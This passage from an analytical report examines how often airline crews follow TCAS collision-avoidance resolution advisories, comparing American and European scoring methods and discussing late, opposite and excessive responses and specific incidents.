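The sample is so large that chance can hardly have affected the results, but the mix of encounters in it matters more. Parallel approaches make up 32% of the sample, and crews complied in 45% of them. In another American analysis that Londner and Moss cite, only 12% of all advisories came during parallel approaches. Parallel approaches are therefore much more common among the Climb and Descend advisories that Londner and Moss scored than among advisories in general.

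Leaving out parallel approaches raises the rate for Climb by 14 percentage points and lowers the rate for Descend by 8. A crew that follows a Climb advisory just before landing usually has to abandon the approach. A crew that receives a Descend advisory on approach is already descending, probably fast enough to count as following the advisory without reacting to it. The 69% for Descend without parallel approaches is therefore a better estimate of how often crews respond than the 77% with them, although it still includes some aircraft that were already descending.

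Londner and Moss describe their rates without parallel approaches as close to those of earlier studies, but their 58% for Climb is 17 points above the 41% from 2009. Their rate for all Climb advisories, 44%, is much closer. The rates for Descend differ between the studies with or without parallel approaches. These differences are not good evidence that crews improved, because the later study covered more airports, removed short advisories and reversals, and combined nine years of data without giving a rate for each year.

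### After the Washington collision

In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The airliner had TCAS, but its crew had no resolution advisory to follow because the aircraft were about 280 feet up, well below the height at which the system can issue one. A National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) press release, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), confirms that the system worked as designed.

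The accident drew attention to earlier advisories at the same airport. AVweb's *NTSB Issues 'Urgent' Call to Prohibit DCA Helo Traffic* reports that helicopters were involved in an average of one resolution advisory a month there from 2011 to 2024, two-thirds of them at night. A Washington Post review of collision warnings at the airport, carried by The Spokesman-Review in February 2025, found that airline pilots had abandoned their landings in at least 24 incidents over three years and had continued without changing course in others. Of these counts, the Post's comes closest to measuring what crews did, but it is not a compliance rate, because an abandoned landing doesn't show how promptly or how well the crew followed TCAS.

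The FAA has also used advisories to find places where traffic conflicts. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), describes an April 2025 FAA review of helicopter routes that drew on TCAS events. In January 2026 the FAA permanently lowered the traffic pattern around Van Nuys Airport, in Los Angeles, by 200 feet. According to its *Timeline of actions for DCA Midair Anniversary*, a trial had reduced the number of TCAS alerts for aircraft landing at nearby Burbank. Neither agency appears to have published newer figures on how often crews comply, so those from 2008 to 2016 are still the most recent for the United States.

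### Can the American and European rates be compared?

The overall rates, 56% in the United States and 55% in Europe under EUROCONTROL's Method B, are similar only by coincidence, because most of the European advisories were Level Off and the American figure includes none. The next table compares only Climb and Descend. The European rates come from Michalski and Drozdowski, and the combined rate for 2009 is an estimate based on the mix of advisories in the FAA's briefing.

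| Study | What counts as following a Climb | Climb | Descend | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, 2005–2006 | Start within 5 s, reach 1,500 ft/min | 13% | Not given | Not given |
| US terminal areas, 2009 | Reach 400 ft/min within 15 s | 41% | 59% | About 47% |
| US network, 2008–2016 | Reach 400 ft/min within 15 s | 44% | 77% | 56% |
| The same, without parallel approaches | Reach 400 ft/min within 15 s | 58% | 69% | 62% |
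| Europe, Method A | Between about 1,200 and 2,200 ft/min at 8 s | 22% | 25% | 24% |
| Europe, Method B | What a standard response could achieve by 8 s | 30% | 34% | 31% |

Crews on the FAA's network appear to comply about twice as often as European crews, but to count as compliant they had to reach only a third of the vertical speed and had almost twice as long to do it. If a level aircraft receives a Climb advisory and the pilot begins a standard pull-up after 7 seconds, the aircraft is climbing at about 480 feet per minute one second later. That response already counts as compliance under the American rule but is too weak under both European methods.

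The published European results give only a range for how many crews would have passed the American rule. Eight seconds after a Climb or Descend advisory, 27% of the aircraft were moving in the right direction fast enough to satisfy Method A or were exceeding its upper limit. Another 61% were level or moving in the right direction at up to 1,200 feet per minute, some above the American threshold of 400 feet per minute and some below. Between 27% and 88% of crews would therefore have passed at that moment, and others could have passed by 15 seconds. The American rates of 56% and 62% fall in the middle of this range.

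Boston offers a fairer comparison with Europe because its test was also demanding. In Boston, 13% of crews met the standard for a Climb advisory, 63% responded too weakly or too late, and 24% went the opposite way. The European figures under Method A are 22%, 57% and 18%, with the other 3% responding excessively. The tests differ, and the European figures come from only 148 advisories, but the large American advantage disappears in this comparison. On both continents, most crews moved in the right direction, and only a minority did so as promptly and firmly as TCAS assumes.

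Even under the same rule, American and European crews would have faced different situations. The American recordings come from around large airports, where pilots meet many light aircraft and can often see them, while the European recordings include much more flying at high altitude. TCAS issued advisories about 60 times as often per flight hour around Boston as in the European data, so American crews had more reason to see them as routine. The American rates also count crews who declined an advisory under the FAA's visual exception as failures.

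Analysts could remove the difference in scoring with data they already have. EUROCONTROL's recordings contain the vertical speeds needed to test responses to its Climb and Descend advisories against 400 feet per minute at 15 seconds. Lincoln Laboratory could apply Method A to its own tracks at 12 seconds, when an error of a few seconds in the advisory's start time matters less than at 8.

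## Late responses compared with the assumed 5 and 2.5 seconds

Michalski and Drozdowski repeated their checks 12 and 16 seconds after the advisory, because a crew that fails the check at 8 seconds may only be slow. By the later checks, many more crews had levelled off as TCAS instructed. But hardly any of the crews that had not responded to a Climb or Descend advisory by 8 seconds had started to respond by 12, so lateness explains little of the poor compliance with those two advisories.

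### Results after 12 and 16 seconds

Drozdowski and Michalski (*HindSight*, 2020) expected better results at 12 seconds because pilots would have had more time to reach the required vertical speed. Under Method A, which compares vertical speed with fixed limits, the share of advisories followed rose from 38% at 8 seconds to 55% at 12 and 58% at 16.

| First advisory | Followed at 8 s | Followed at 12 s | Followed at 16 s |
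|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 33 of 148 (22%) | 19 of 91 (21%) | 6 of 42 (14%) |
| Descend | 31 of 122 (25%) | 27 of 88 (31%) | 9 of 39 (23%) |
| Level Off, upward sense | 147 of 353 (42%) | 216 of 320 (68%) | 198 of 282 (70%) |
| Level Off, downward sense | 177 of 406 (44%) | 219 of 375 (58%) | 199 of 342 (58%) |
| All, including Maintain Vertical Speed | 391 of 1,032 (38%) | 482 of 875 (55%) | 413 of 706 (58%) |

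Level Off accounts for nearly all of the rise. Its rate, with both senses combined, rose from 43% to 63% and then to 64%. The rate for Climb and Descend combined rose from 24% to 26% and then fell to 19%.

Each later check covers only the advisories that were still active, which changes the mix of advisory types. Level Off advisories lasted about 28 seconds on average, compared with 13 for Climb and 16 for Descend. At 16 seconds, 82% of the Level Off advisories were still active but only 30% of the others. The Level Off share of the scored sample therefore grew from 74% at 8 seconds to 88% at 16, which raises the overall rate even if no crew does anything differently.

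If the mix had stayed as it was at 8 seconds, the overall rate would have been 53% at 12 seconds and 52% at 16. Most of the increase between 8 and 12 seconds therefore comes from a change in what the aircraft were doing, while the further rise from 55% at 12 seconds to 58% at 16 comes entirely from the change in the mix.

The improvement for Level Off is also too large to come from advisories dropping out of the sample. Between the checks at 8 and 12 seconds, 64 Level Off advisories ended. Even if crews had followed none of them, the rate at 8 seconds among the remaining advisories would have been 47%, which is 16 percentage points below the rate at 12 seconds.

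The fall for Climb, from 22% to 14%, includes crews who left the "followed" category by climbing too fast. With those crews counted, the share who had reached at least the minimum speed rose slightly, from 25% at 8 seconds to 29% at 12 and 31% at 16. The last figure is based on only 42 advisories.

Crews who respond well can also drop out of the sample, because TCAS weakens a Climb advisory once there is enough separation. Crews who responded badly may therefore be overrepresented among those remaining at 16 seconds. There was no sign of this for Climb advisories between 8 and 12 seconds, but Michalski and Drozdowski did not publish the same comparison for 12 to 16 seconds.

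Even so, the crews who failed at 16 seconds had plenty of time to respond. A level aircraft can start a standard pull-up as late as 13.5 seconds after a Climb advisory and still pass, and one descending at 2,000 feet per minute can start as late as 9.4 seconds after it. Crews responded too weakly or in the opposite direction to 56 (69%) of the 81 Climb and Descend advisories still active at 16 seconds.

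### Late crews and unfinished manoeuvres

Under Method A, many of the crews who failed at 8 seconds and passed at 12 may have started on time but needed longer to stop a fast climb or descent. The rise therefore does not show that a sixth of crews were late.

Method B allows for the time the manoeuvre takes, and under it the overall rate does not rise, at 55% at 8 seconds and 54% at 12. For Level Off, Method B applied to the full sample already gives 63% at 8 seconds, a rate Method A reaches only at 12. Much of the apparent improvement is therefore due to the time the manoeuvre takes.

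The rate under Method B stayed steady even though many crews' responses changed between 8 and 12 seconds. In that time, 86 crews went from a weak response or none to following the advisory, while 67 crews who had been following fell behind and another 60 went too far. A pilot can fall behind without easing off, because Method B requires more at 12 seconds than at 8. A gentle pull-up that was just enough at 8 seconds can be too little at 12.

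### Crews who caught up and crews who did not

Michalski and Drozdowski's tables track each crew from one check to the next, which distinguishes crews who responded late from those who never responded. The table below covers the crews whose response at 8 seconds was weak or absent. The Level Off rows combine both senses and include only advisories that lasted at least 16 seconds, so none had ended by 12 seconds.

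| Response at 8 s | Crews | Ended by 12 s | Following at 12 s | Weak at 12 s | No response at 12 s | Opposite at 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, Climb | 61 | 24 | 3 | 33 | 1 | 0 |
| Weak, Descend | 43 | 14 | 3 | 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Weak, Level Off | 177 | 0 | 78 | 98 | 1 | 0 |
| None, Climb | 35 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| None, Descend | 28 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 16 | 2 |
| None, Level Off | 14 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

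Of the 35 crews who had not responded to a Climb advisory at 8 seconds, none had begun to climb by 12 seconds. Twenty had still not responded, 2 had started to move the wrong way, and for the other 13 the advisory had ended. Among crews who had not responded to a Descend advisory at 8 seconds, one had begun to descend by 12 seconds.

Of these Climb and Descend advisories, 41 were still active at 12 seconds, and only one crew had started to respond in the right direction. A standard pull-up begun within 11.4 seconds of the advisory would produce a visible change by the second check. If the other crews were merely slow, their delay was more than twice what TCAS assumes.

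Some of the 22 crews whose advisories ended between the two checks may have responded after the first one. But the 40 crews known not to have responded correctly by 12 seconds alone make up 15% of all crews who received a Climb or Descend advisory.

Most weak responses to Climb and Descend were also not due to lateness. Of the 66 that could be checked again at 12 seconds, only 6 had caught up, and 57 were still weak. A pilot in level flight who started a standard pull-up at 7 seconds instead of 5 would have a weak response at 8 seconds, but would reach the required climb rate about 10 seconds after the advisory and pass the check at 12. Crews whose response is still weak at 12 seconds have therefore usually pulled up too gently or settled for too low a vertical speed.

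Aircraft that were moving fast in the wrong direction when the advisory came are an exception. If an aircraft is descending at more than about 1,000 feet per minute, 4 extra seconds may not make up for a late start, and the crew's response can still look weak at 12 seconds even if it was only slightly late. Some of the 57 may be such cases.

Of the 191 crews that at first responded weakly or not at all to a Level Off advisory, 80 (42%) had caught up by 12 seconds, compared with 6 of 107 (6%) for Climb and Descend. Michalski and Drozdowski think the late responses to Level Off may reflect a common belief that pilots continue to the next flight level before levelling off. They describe one aircraft that complied more than 20 seconds after the advisory. Some crews may have been levelling off at their assigned altitude anyway.

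The American results also suggest that responding a few seconds late is not the main problem. Londner and Moss found that 44% of crews still failed the American rule, which gives them 15 seconds to reach 400 feet per minute. *Improving pilot understanding of TCAS through the traffic situation display* (Cleveland, 2013) cites six months of FAA monitoring in which only 50 to 60% of aircraft exceeded 400 feet per minute during advisories that called for 1,500.

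Cleveland treats the pilot's response as a decision rather than a reflex. The pilot may follow the advisory, ignore it, avoid the other aircraft another way or call the controller, and may check the traffic display first. The display emphasises how near the other aircraft is, whereas TCAS often bases its advisories on how soon it will arrive, so a pilot who checks the display may see no reason for the advisory. A pilot who decides the advisory is wrong will not follow it, even after 12 seconds. In one incident report Cleveland quotes, a pilot complained that TCAS "clearly did not give appropriate guidance" when it commanded a descent towards a descending aircraft.

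### Strengthened and reversed advisories

For a changed advisory, TCAS assumes a delay of only 2.5 seconds. The table gives the Method A results for the 29 cases in the European data where a second advisory told a crew to climb or descend. It leaves out weakenings and two Maintain Vertical Speed advisories.

| Second advisory | Number at 8 s | Followed | Too weak | Opposite | Excessive | Followed at 12 s |
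|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 11 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| Descend | 12 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 8 |
| Reversed Climb | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| Reversed Descend | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Increase Climb | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 1 |
| All | 29 | 9 | 14 | 4 | 2 | 5 of 16 |

Crews followed 31% of these advisories at 8 seconds and 31% of those still active at 12 seconds. Michalski and Drozdowski call this result particularly concerning. Allowing for chance, the true rate at 8 seconds could be anywhere from about 17% to 49%. Third and later advisories add only three more instructions to climb or descend, and crews followed one of them.

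These results are weak evidence of whether pilots start to respond within 2.5 seconds, because a crew can start later than that and still pass. A level aircraft whose advisory changes to Climb passes at 8 seconds if the pilot begins a standard pull-up within 5.5 seconds, more than twice the assumed delay. For Increase Climb, a pilot who is already climbing at 1,500 feet per minute and pulls up at the assumed 0.35 g can wait 7 seconds. Even in a reversal between a full descent and a full climb, a pilot who starts within 4 seconds passes.

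A failure also does not show that the crew reacted slowly to the change. TCAS may have strengthened the advisory because the crew was not following the first one. If the pilot then continues to do nothing, the second failure continues the first, and the 2.5 seconds hardly matter. A pilot could also react in 2 seconds but pull up too gently. The radar reports cannot establish whether the crew reacted slowly, because the advisory may have changed up to 4 seconds before the ground received the report.

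### Delays measured directly

Simulators avoid the timing problem because researchers know when each advisory was issued. In the NASA experiment by Chappell and colleagues, pilots first moved the controls after an average of 1.9 seconds and took longer than 5 seconds only once. Their aircraft reached 1,500 feet per minute in well under 8 seconds on average.

Only 31% of European crews followed Climb and Descend advisories under EUROCONTROL's Method B. Most would have passed either of its methods at 8 seconds if they had flown like the pilots described above. On ordinary flights, crews may be surprised, busy or unconvinced.

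*Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) describes a later series of experiments that gave pilots more reason to hesitate. Airline pilots flew a simulator with a working TCAS while an air traffic controller guided them through busy traffic into Dallas/Fort Worth. The experimenters urged them to use their best judgement to resolve traffic conflicts. On average, pilots complied for 96.6% of the time an advisory was active, and they complied fully in 68% of the runs.

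Both figures measure compliance rather than delay. The measure behind the 96.6% probably allows for the time a pilot needs to respond, or includes advisories that the aircraft already satisfied. It cannot be the share of time the aircraft spent at the required vertical speed after starting from level flight, because an aircraft making a standard response to a Climb advisory takes 8.1 seconds to reach that speed, about a third of a 25-second advisory.

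If pilots complied 100% of the time in 68% of the runs and 96.6% of the time on average, they must have complied about 89% of the time in the other runs. Most lapses in the simulator were therefore probably brief, unlike those of the European crews who showed no response at either 8 or 12 seconds.

Pritchett and Fleming also tried several ways to improve compliance. Training worked better than changing the traffic display or flying the advisory automatically. The display changes had no significant effect. Automatic flying led to full compliance more often, but greatly reduced the percentage of time in compliance for climbs that crossed the other aircraft's altitude.

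*Training pilots for collision avoidance within a realistic operating context* describes simulator training in which TCAS and the controller gave pilots conflicting information. Pilots who took it complied more often in such conflicts. The 18 trained pilots also disconnected the autopilot and came into compliance sooner than 16 pilots without the training. Some of the delay therefore comes from uncertainty about what to do, which training can reduce, rather than from a fixed limit on how fast people react.

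Researchers have tested the first assumed delay directly, and pilots in the NASA simulator easily responded within 5 seconds. It is less clear whether airline crews usually do so in service, because a response that looks weak on radar may be either late or too gentle. Researchers have not tested the assumed 2.5-second delay in a comparable way. In a summary of a later simulator study, Chappell describes pilots' responses to changed advisories as quick, which is too vague to compare with 2.5 seconds.

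Airlines could make that comparison using their own flight recorders. The *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* applies Method B to recorded vertical speeds, including those after a changed advisory, and its instructions are to start checking at 6 seconds. Suppose TCAS reverses a Climb advisory while the aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute. After 6 seconds, a pilot who started pushing over at 0.35 g after 2.5 seconds is descending at about 865 feet per minute, while one who started after 5 seconds is still climbing at about 825 feet per minute. Method B allows a tolerance of 300 feet per minute, so a crew that manoeuvres at the assumed rate fails if it starts more than about half a second later than the assumed 2.5 seconds.

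McCollum's *First-Time Measures of Pilot Performance Have Potential to Transform Aviation Safety* describes how researchers at MITRE have begun to measure how crews carry out safety-critical manoeuvres on real flights. One example it gives of what they could measure is the time a pilot takes to avoid another aircraft after an alert. To test the TCAS assumptions, researchers would need to record separately when the pilot starts to respond and how hard the aircraft accelerates, for both first and changed advisories.

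## Opposite and excessive responses

A crew that flies against its advisory can be in more danger than one that does nothing, because the other aircraft may be moving in the same direction as it follows a coordinated advisory. The frequency of opposite responses is the result in Michalski and Drozdowski's European data that depends most on the scoring method. Eight seconds after the first advisory, Method A classifies 348 of 1,032 responses (34%) as opposite, while Method B classifies 10 of 1,029 (1%) as opposite on the same flights.

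### Why one method finds 34% and the other 1%

Method A is based mainly on which way the aircraft is moving, while Method B is based on how its vertical speed has changed. Their results differ mostly for Level Off, which accounts for 315 of Method A's 348 cases. Under Method A, even a standard response to Level Off counts as opposite at 8 seconds if the aircraft was climbing or descending faster than 1,948 feet per minute when the advisory came.

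Under Method B, only 31 crews in the whole sample showed no response to Level Off and one moved the wrong way, so at least 283 of these 315 aircraft had slowed their climb or descent by more than 300 feet per minute. In those aircraft, the crew or the autopilot had begun to level off but had not finished.

Unfinished manoeuvres should disappear from the count as time passes, and most of them do.

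| First advisory | Opposite at 8 s (Method A) | At 12 s | At 16 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 26 of 148 (18%) | 15 of 91 (16%) | 9 of 42 (21%) |
| Descend | 7 of 122 (6%) | 5 of 88 (6%) | 2 of 39 (5%) |
| Level Off, upward sense | 143 of 353 (41%) | 49 of 320 (15%) | 21 of 282 (7%) |
| Level Off, downward sense | 172 of 406 (42%) | 83 of 375 (22%) | 47 of 342 (14%) |

The number of opposite responses to Level Off fell from 315 to 132 between the first two checks, but only 64 of the advisories ended in that time. At least 119 crews must therefore have slowed their climb or descent enough that their responses no longer counted as opposite.

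The cases that remain at 16 seconds are harder to excuse, because an aircraft climbing at 2,100 feet per minute avoids the label at that check if the pilot begins a standard response within 12.7 seconds. Most of the 68 remaining Level Off crews therefore probably responded very late or very gently. Michalski and Drozdowski describe truly inappropriate responses as infrequent, and in their example of a crew that levelled off late, the aircraft still passed 952 feet vertically from the other traffic.

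For Climb advisories, the share of opposite responses does not fall. Some aircraft were still descending 16 seconds after the advisory, which is long enough to stop almost any descent.

Method B has the reverse weakness. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,000 feet per minute when it receives a Climb advisory, and the pilot does nothing. Over the next eight seconds it descends another 133 feet at the same rate. Method A classifies this as an opposite response, but Method B classifies it as no response, just as it would if the crew had stayed level.

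This group includes eight descending aircraft that received Climb and one climbing aircraft that received Descend. The 31 crews that showed no response to Level Off were also still moving against the sense of their advisory. Adding these 40 cases to Method B's 10 gives 50, or about 5% of the sample. This estimate is rough because some of the 50 may have been about to respond, but it is a better measure of the danger than either 34% or 1%.

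The press report *Risks from in flight pilot error persist* attributes to EUROCONTROL an analysis of some 800 European incidents in one year, in which roughly 8% of pilots did the opposite of what TCAS commanded. The report does not define "opposite", so the figure cannot be used to choose between the methods.

Flight-recorder data could show how many of the responses that Method A classified as opposite were merely late, because it would distinguish a pilot who started to respond after 9 seconds from one who never responded.

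Whether continuing to descend after a Climb advisory counts as an "opposite" response depends on the definition, and recorder data would not resolve it. The *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* grades responses by Method B, which does not label this response "opposite", so an airline safety manager who searches its results only for that word will miss crews who respond this way.

### Misreading "Adjust vertical speed, adjust"

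The best-documented wrong-way error involves the advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which Level Off replaced. TCAS version 7.0 used it to limit a climb or descent to 2,000, 1,000, 500 or 0 feet per minute. The correct response was always to reduce vertical speed, but the announcement gave no direction.

EUROCONTROL (2003) reports at least 12 events in 14 months in which a crew increased its vertical speed when the advisory called for reducing it. In each case the aircraft was due to level off 1,000 feet above or below another. Monitoring at a large European airline found that about 4% of initial responses were opposite to the advisory. Most of those crews quickly corrected themselves, but a few of the events were serious.

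In one of EUROCONTROL's examples, an Airbus A320 was climbing to 26,000 feet at about 3,300 feet per minute. As it passed 25,300 feet, TCAS issued an advisory to reduce the climb rate to 1,000 feet per minute. The crew instead increased it to more than 6,000 feet per minute. TCAS then strengthened the advisory to Descend, which the crew followed, but the aircraft still overshot its assigned altitude by 1,200 feet. The crew of a second A320, level at 27,000 feet, received and followed a Climb advisory. The two aircraft passed 300 feet apart vertically and 0.8 nautical miles horizontally. In a simulation with the correct response, the first aircraft levelled off as planned and the second never received an advisory.

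The blog post *TCAS revisited* (2006) describes a similar event, taken from EUROCONTROL's advice to pilots. An Airbus A319 was climbing to 26,000 feet at 2,500 feet per minute while a Fokker 100 descended towards it. The A319's pilot responded to "Adjust vertical speed" by climbing at 7,000 feet per minute. Although the Fokker's crew followed their advisory correctly, the two aircraft passed at the same altitude, 1.3 nautical miles apart. Learmount, in *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts*, describes this event as one of a series of recent mistakes that led EUROCONTROL to repeat its advice.

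Cockpit displays and training contributed to the problem, as well as the announcement. In all 12 events that EUROCONTROL counted, the advisory appeared on a small vertical speed tape or a semicircular scale at the edge of the main flight display, which some pilots found hard to read. The airline also found that its simulator sessions began only with Climb or Descend advisories. Pilots saw "Adjust vertical speed" only if TCAS later changed the first advisory, so they had little practice with the one they were most likely to receive first in service.

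EASA's *Misinterpretation of ACAS Resolution Advisory (RA) Aural Annunciation Messages* (2009) likewise attributes wrong responses to the announcements and the displays. SKYbrary's *Misinterpretation of TCAS RA Aural Annunciation Messages* reports that pilots also occasionally misinterpret "Monitor vertical speed" and "Maintain vertical speed". Version 7.1 kept both announcements.

### What "Level off" changed

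The milder vertical speed limits were meant to let crews continue to their assigned altitude at a safer rate. Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, explain that wrong responses were defeating this purpose. European monitoring between 2001 and 2005 had found an unexpectedly high number of these responses. Version 7.1 therefore replaced the limits with the Level Off advisory.

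An aircraft that levels off early in response to the new advisory might, in crowded airspace, come into conflict with a third aircraft that it would otherwise have avoided. Engineers tested for this by replaying real encounters around Boston with the old and new logic.

In *Operational performance of CP115 in Boston airspace*, Drévillon (2007) studied CP115, a proposal to replace "Adjust vertical speed" advisories with "Level Off". The 992 advisories from six months of 2006 included 92 initial "Adjust vertical speed" advisories, of which simulation reproduced 66. Many of these already required level flight, so CP115 would have changed only 29. Drévillon concentrated on the 15 of those that had other traffic nearby. Level Off increased vertical separation from the threat in all 15, by an average of 65 feet, and no third aircraft came close enough to cause a traffic advisory.

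One of the 15 encounters exposed a weakness in the old logic. Two aircraft were climbing out of Boston, one above the other. TCAS instructed the upper crew to maintain 2,500 feet per minute and the lower crew to limit its climb to 2,000, then reduced the limit to 1,000 three seconds later. Both crews responded appropriately, but the aircraft passed with 300 feet of vertical separation, 50 less than the TCAS target. When the encounter was simulated with a Level Off advisory for the lower aircraft, the separation was 410 feet.

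Espindle and colleagues repeated the exercise with 16 months of Boston data, including the months Drévillon used. The change affected 28 of the encounters they could reproduce. Separation increased or stayed the same in 27 of these and fell by about 50 feet in one. The new logic caused no additional advisories against third aircraft.

Both replays assume that pilots respond correctly, so they test the side effects of Level Off but not whether pilots understand it better. The best available evidence on pilots' understanding is an imperfect comparison between the airline's results from before the change and the European radar data from after it. Using Method B, Michalski and Drozdowski found one response in the wrong direction among 759 initial Level Off advisories. They should have found about 30 if crews still responded in the wrong direction 4% of the time.

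Misreading has probably become rarer, but it is uncertain by how much. The airline's 4% included mistakes that pilots quickly corrected, and a radar check at 8 seconds would miss many of those. No published study appears to have measured responses the same way before and after version 7.1.

Opposite responses still occur with version 7.1. EUROCONTROL's *Level Off RA not followed* (2022) describes two aircraft with this version that were approaching adjacent levels on crossing tracks. Both crews received a Level Off RA. One levelled off within 5 seconds, while the other increased its descent, reaching 2,700 feet per minute at the closest point. The aircraft passed 0.8 nautical miles apart horizontally and 1,035 feet apart vertically, instead of the 1,293 feet that a correct response would have given. The second crew did not realise its mistake until investigators told it, so a reporting scheme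 that relies on pilots noticing their own mistakes would have missed this case.

### Crews who chose to go the other way

Clearer wording does not help when a crew understands the advisory but decides not to follow it. EUROCONTROL (2002) describes five incidents in which a crew received a Climb advisory and descended. In each, the other aircraft had received a coordinated Descend advisory.

| Aircraft that descended | Altitude | Why the crew descended | What happened |
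|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 | 7,000 ft | The controller told it to | Crossed an ATR 72's altitude less than 1 nautical mile away |
| Airbus A321 | Above 28,000 ft | The controller told it to, and the pilot preferred to avoid the traffic by sight | Passed a Boeing 737 with 100 ft vertically and less than 2 nautical miles horizontally |
| BAe 146 | About 6,000 ft | The pilot could see the traffic and had wrong information about its altitude | Passed a Boeing 747 with 100 ft vertically and 0.5 nautical miles horizontally |
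| Boeing 747 | 37,000 ft | The pilot could see the traffic | Passed about 10 metres beneath a DC-10 |
| Boeing 737 | 37,000 ft | It was already at its maximum certified altitude | Descended towards an aircraft that was also descending |

The first two crews trusted the controller rather than TCAS, as the Russian crew did in the Überlingen collision. The controller in the first incident did not know about the 737's Climb advisory, and told the 737 again to descend just after the ATR 72's pilot reported a Descend advisory. EUROCONTROL calculates that if the 737 had climbed, the two aircraft would have passed 600 feet apart after each moved only 300 feet.

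In the BAe 146 incident, the pilot could see a Boeing 747 but could not tell that it was descending. A heavy aircraft at low speed can fly nose-up even in a descent. The pilot descended to pass below the 747, which was following its own advisory and ended up 1,200 feet from its original path.

The 747 pilot who passed beneath the DC-10 was following company procedures, which at the time gave visual avoidance priority over TCAS. A violent last-second manoeuvre injured passengers and flight attendants. Espindle and colleagues describe what appears to be the same event, over Japan on 31 January 2001. They add that TCAS failed to reverse its advisory when a reversal might have helped. Version 7.1 also changed the logic for those situations.

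Another Boeing 737 at its maximum altitude also received a Climb advisory, and its pilot gained only about 100 feet. Even that added to the separation, because the intruder was descending. A crew that cannot climb at the required rate should therefore climb as much as it can, or at least stay level.

EUROCONTROL chose these incidents as teaching examples, so they cannot show how often crews make such decisions. Radar recordings analysed by Method B show that 9 of 270 crews moved against an initial Climb or Descend advisory, but not how many had misread it and how many had decided against it.

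### Responses that go too far

A response can also be excessive. For an initial Level Off, this usually means the aircraft has gone through level flight and is moving the other way at more than 500 feet per minute.

| Advisory | Excessive at 8 s | At 12 s | At 16 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Climb | 4 of 148 (3%) | 7 of 91 (8%) | 7 of 42 (17%) |
| First Descend | 5 of 122 (4%) | 3 of 88 (3%) | 3 of 39 (8%) |
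| First Level Off | 37 of 759 (5%) | 84 of 695 (12%) | 128 of 624 (21%) |
| All first advisories | 46 of 1,032 (4.5%) | 94 of 875 (11%) | 138 of 706 (20%) |
| Second advisory, Level Off | 63 of 138 (46%) | 24 of 112 (21%) | Not given |

The number of excessive responses to initial Level Off advisories more than tripled while the number of active advisories fell, so the rise is real. By Method B, 78 crews were responding excessively to Level Off at 12 seconds, and 53 of them had been following the advisory at 8 seconds. Those 53 aircraft had reduced their vertical speed as TCAS required, then kept changing it in the same direction. Radar does not show whether the crews wanted more space or overshot by accident.

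Michalski and Drozdowski consider excessive responses unlikely to reduce separation from the aircraft that caused the advisory. The risk is that the crew flies into the path of a third aircraft.

The distinction between opposite and excessive responses matters most when TCAS weakens a Climb or Descend advisory to Level Off. The new advisory keeps the sense of the old one, so continuing to climb after a weakened Climb counts as an excessive response, even though the same climb after an initial downward Level Off would count as opposite. Nearly half of crews were still climbing or descending too fast 8 seconds after the change.

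The scoring does not explain this result. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet per minute has to reduce its climb rate by only 1,000 feet per minute to pass, which takes about 2 seconds at 0.25 g. The pilot could wait almost 6 seconds, more than twice the assumed delay, before starting.

Michalski and Drozdowski suggest that pilots hesitate to give up a vertical speed that is taking them away from danger. The results at 12 seconds fit this explanation, because many crews did level off, but late. The number of excessive responses fell from 63 to 24, while only 26 of the advisories ended, so at least 13 crews reduced their vertical speed after the first check.

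At 1,500 feet per minute, each second of delay in levelling off adds 25 feet to an aircraft's deviation from its assigned altitude. In an incident that EUROCONTROL described in 2003, a Fokker 100 had levelled off at 11,000 feet when a Cessna 182 climbed 700 feet above its assigned altitude of 10,000 feet. The Fokker's crew followed a Climb advisory, which TCAS weakened after 10 seconds. The crew kept climbing until TCAS announced "Clear of conflict", and the aircraft ended up 1,100 feet above its assigned altitude. Simulations suggest that levelling off when TCAS weakened the advisory would have limited the deviation to about 200 feet.

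Such deviations were common at the time. In 2002, about 30% of deviations in response to advisories exceeded 600 feet, and EUROCONTROL judged a very large proportion of these unnecessary. To reduce such deviations, version 7.0 had already added a green band that appeared on the vertical speed display when an advisory weakened, and changed the announcement from "Monitor vertical speed" to "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". In the European radar data, crews are often slow to level off even with the clearer announcement in version 7.1, but the data do not include altitude deviations to compare with those from 2002.

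A deviation of 1,000 feet can take an aircraft to the next occupied level. In the first of the 2002 incidents, the Boeing 737's descent caused TCAS to strengthen the ATR 72's advisory to Increase Descent. The ATR's crew followed it and came into conflict with a third aircraft at 5,000 feet. The ATR's large deviation resulted from the 737 crew's mistake, not from any error by its own crew.

TCAS can deal with a third aircraft if the crews respond accurately. EUROCONTROL (2006) describes a Boeing 737 that was descending on an advisory to avoid one aircraft when it came into conflict with a Boeing 757 below. TCAS issued a descend advisory to the 757 and a level-off advisory to the 737, and both crews complied. The 737 passed 1,300 feet below the first aircraft and 1,000 feet above the 757. If its crew had been as slow to level off as many of those in the European data, the 737 would have passed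 less than 1,000 feet above the 757.

Conflicts involving more than two aircraft are rare. Michalski and Drozdowski found none in the 1,084 encounters they examined, although dozens of crews responded excessively.

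## Which circumstances predict whether a crew follows

American crews are least likely to follow an advisory that reverses what the aircraft is doing, especially just before landing. Londner and Moss found this with a statistical model of the 80,955 encounters in their sample. In the European data, crews in level flight rarely follow Climb and Descend advisories, and compliance is no better at high altitude, where pilots are less likely to see the other aircraft.

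### The Bayesian network

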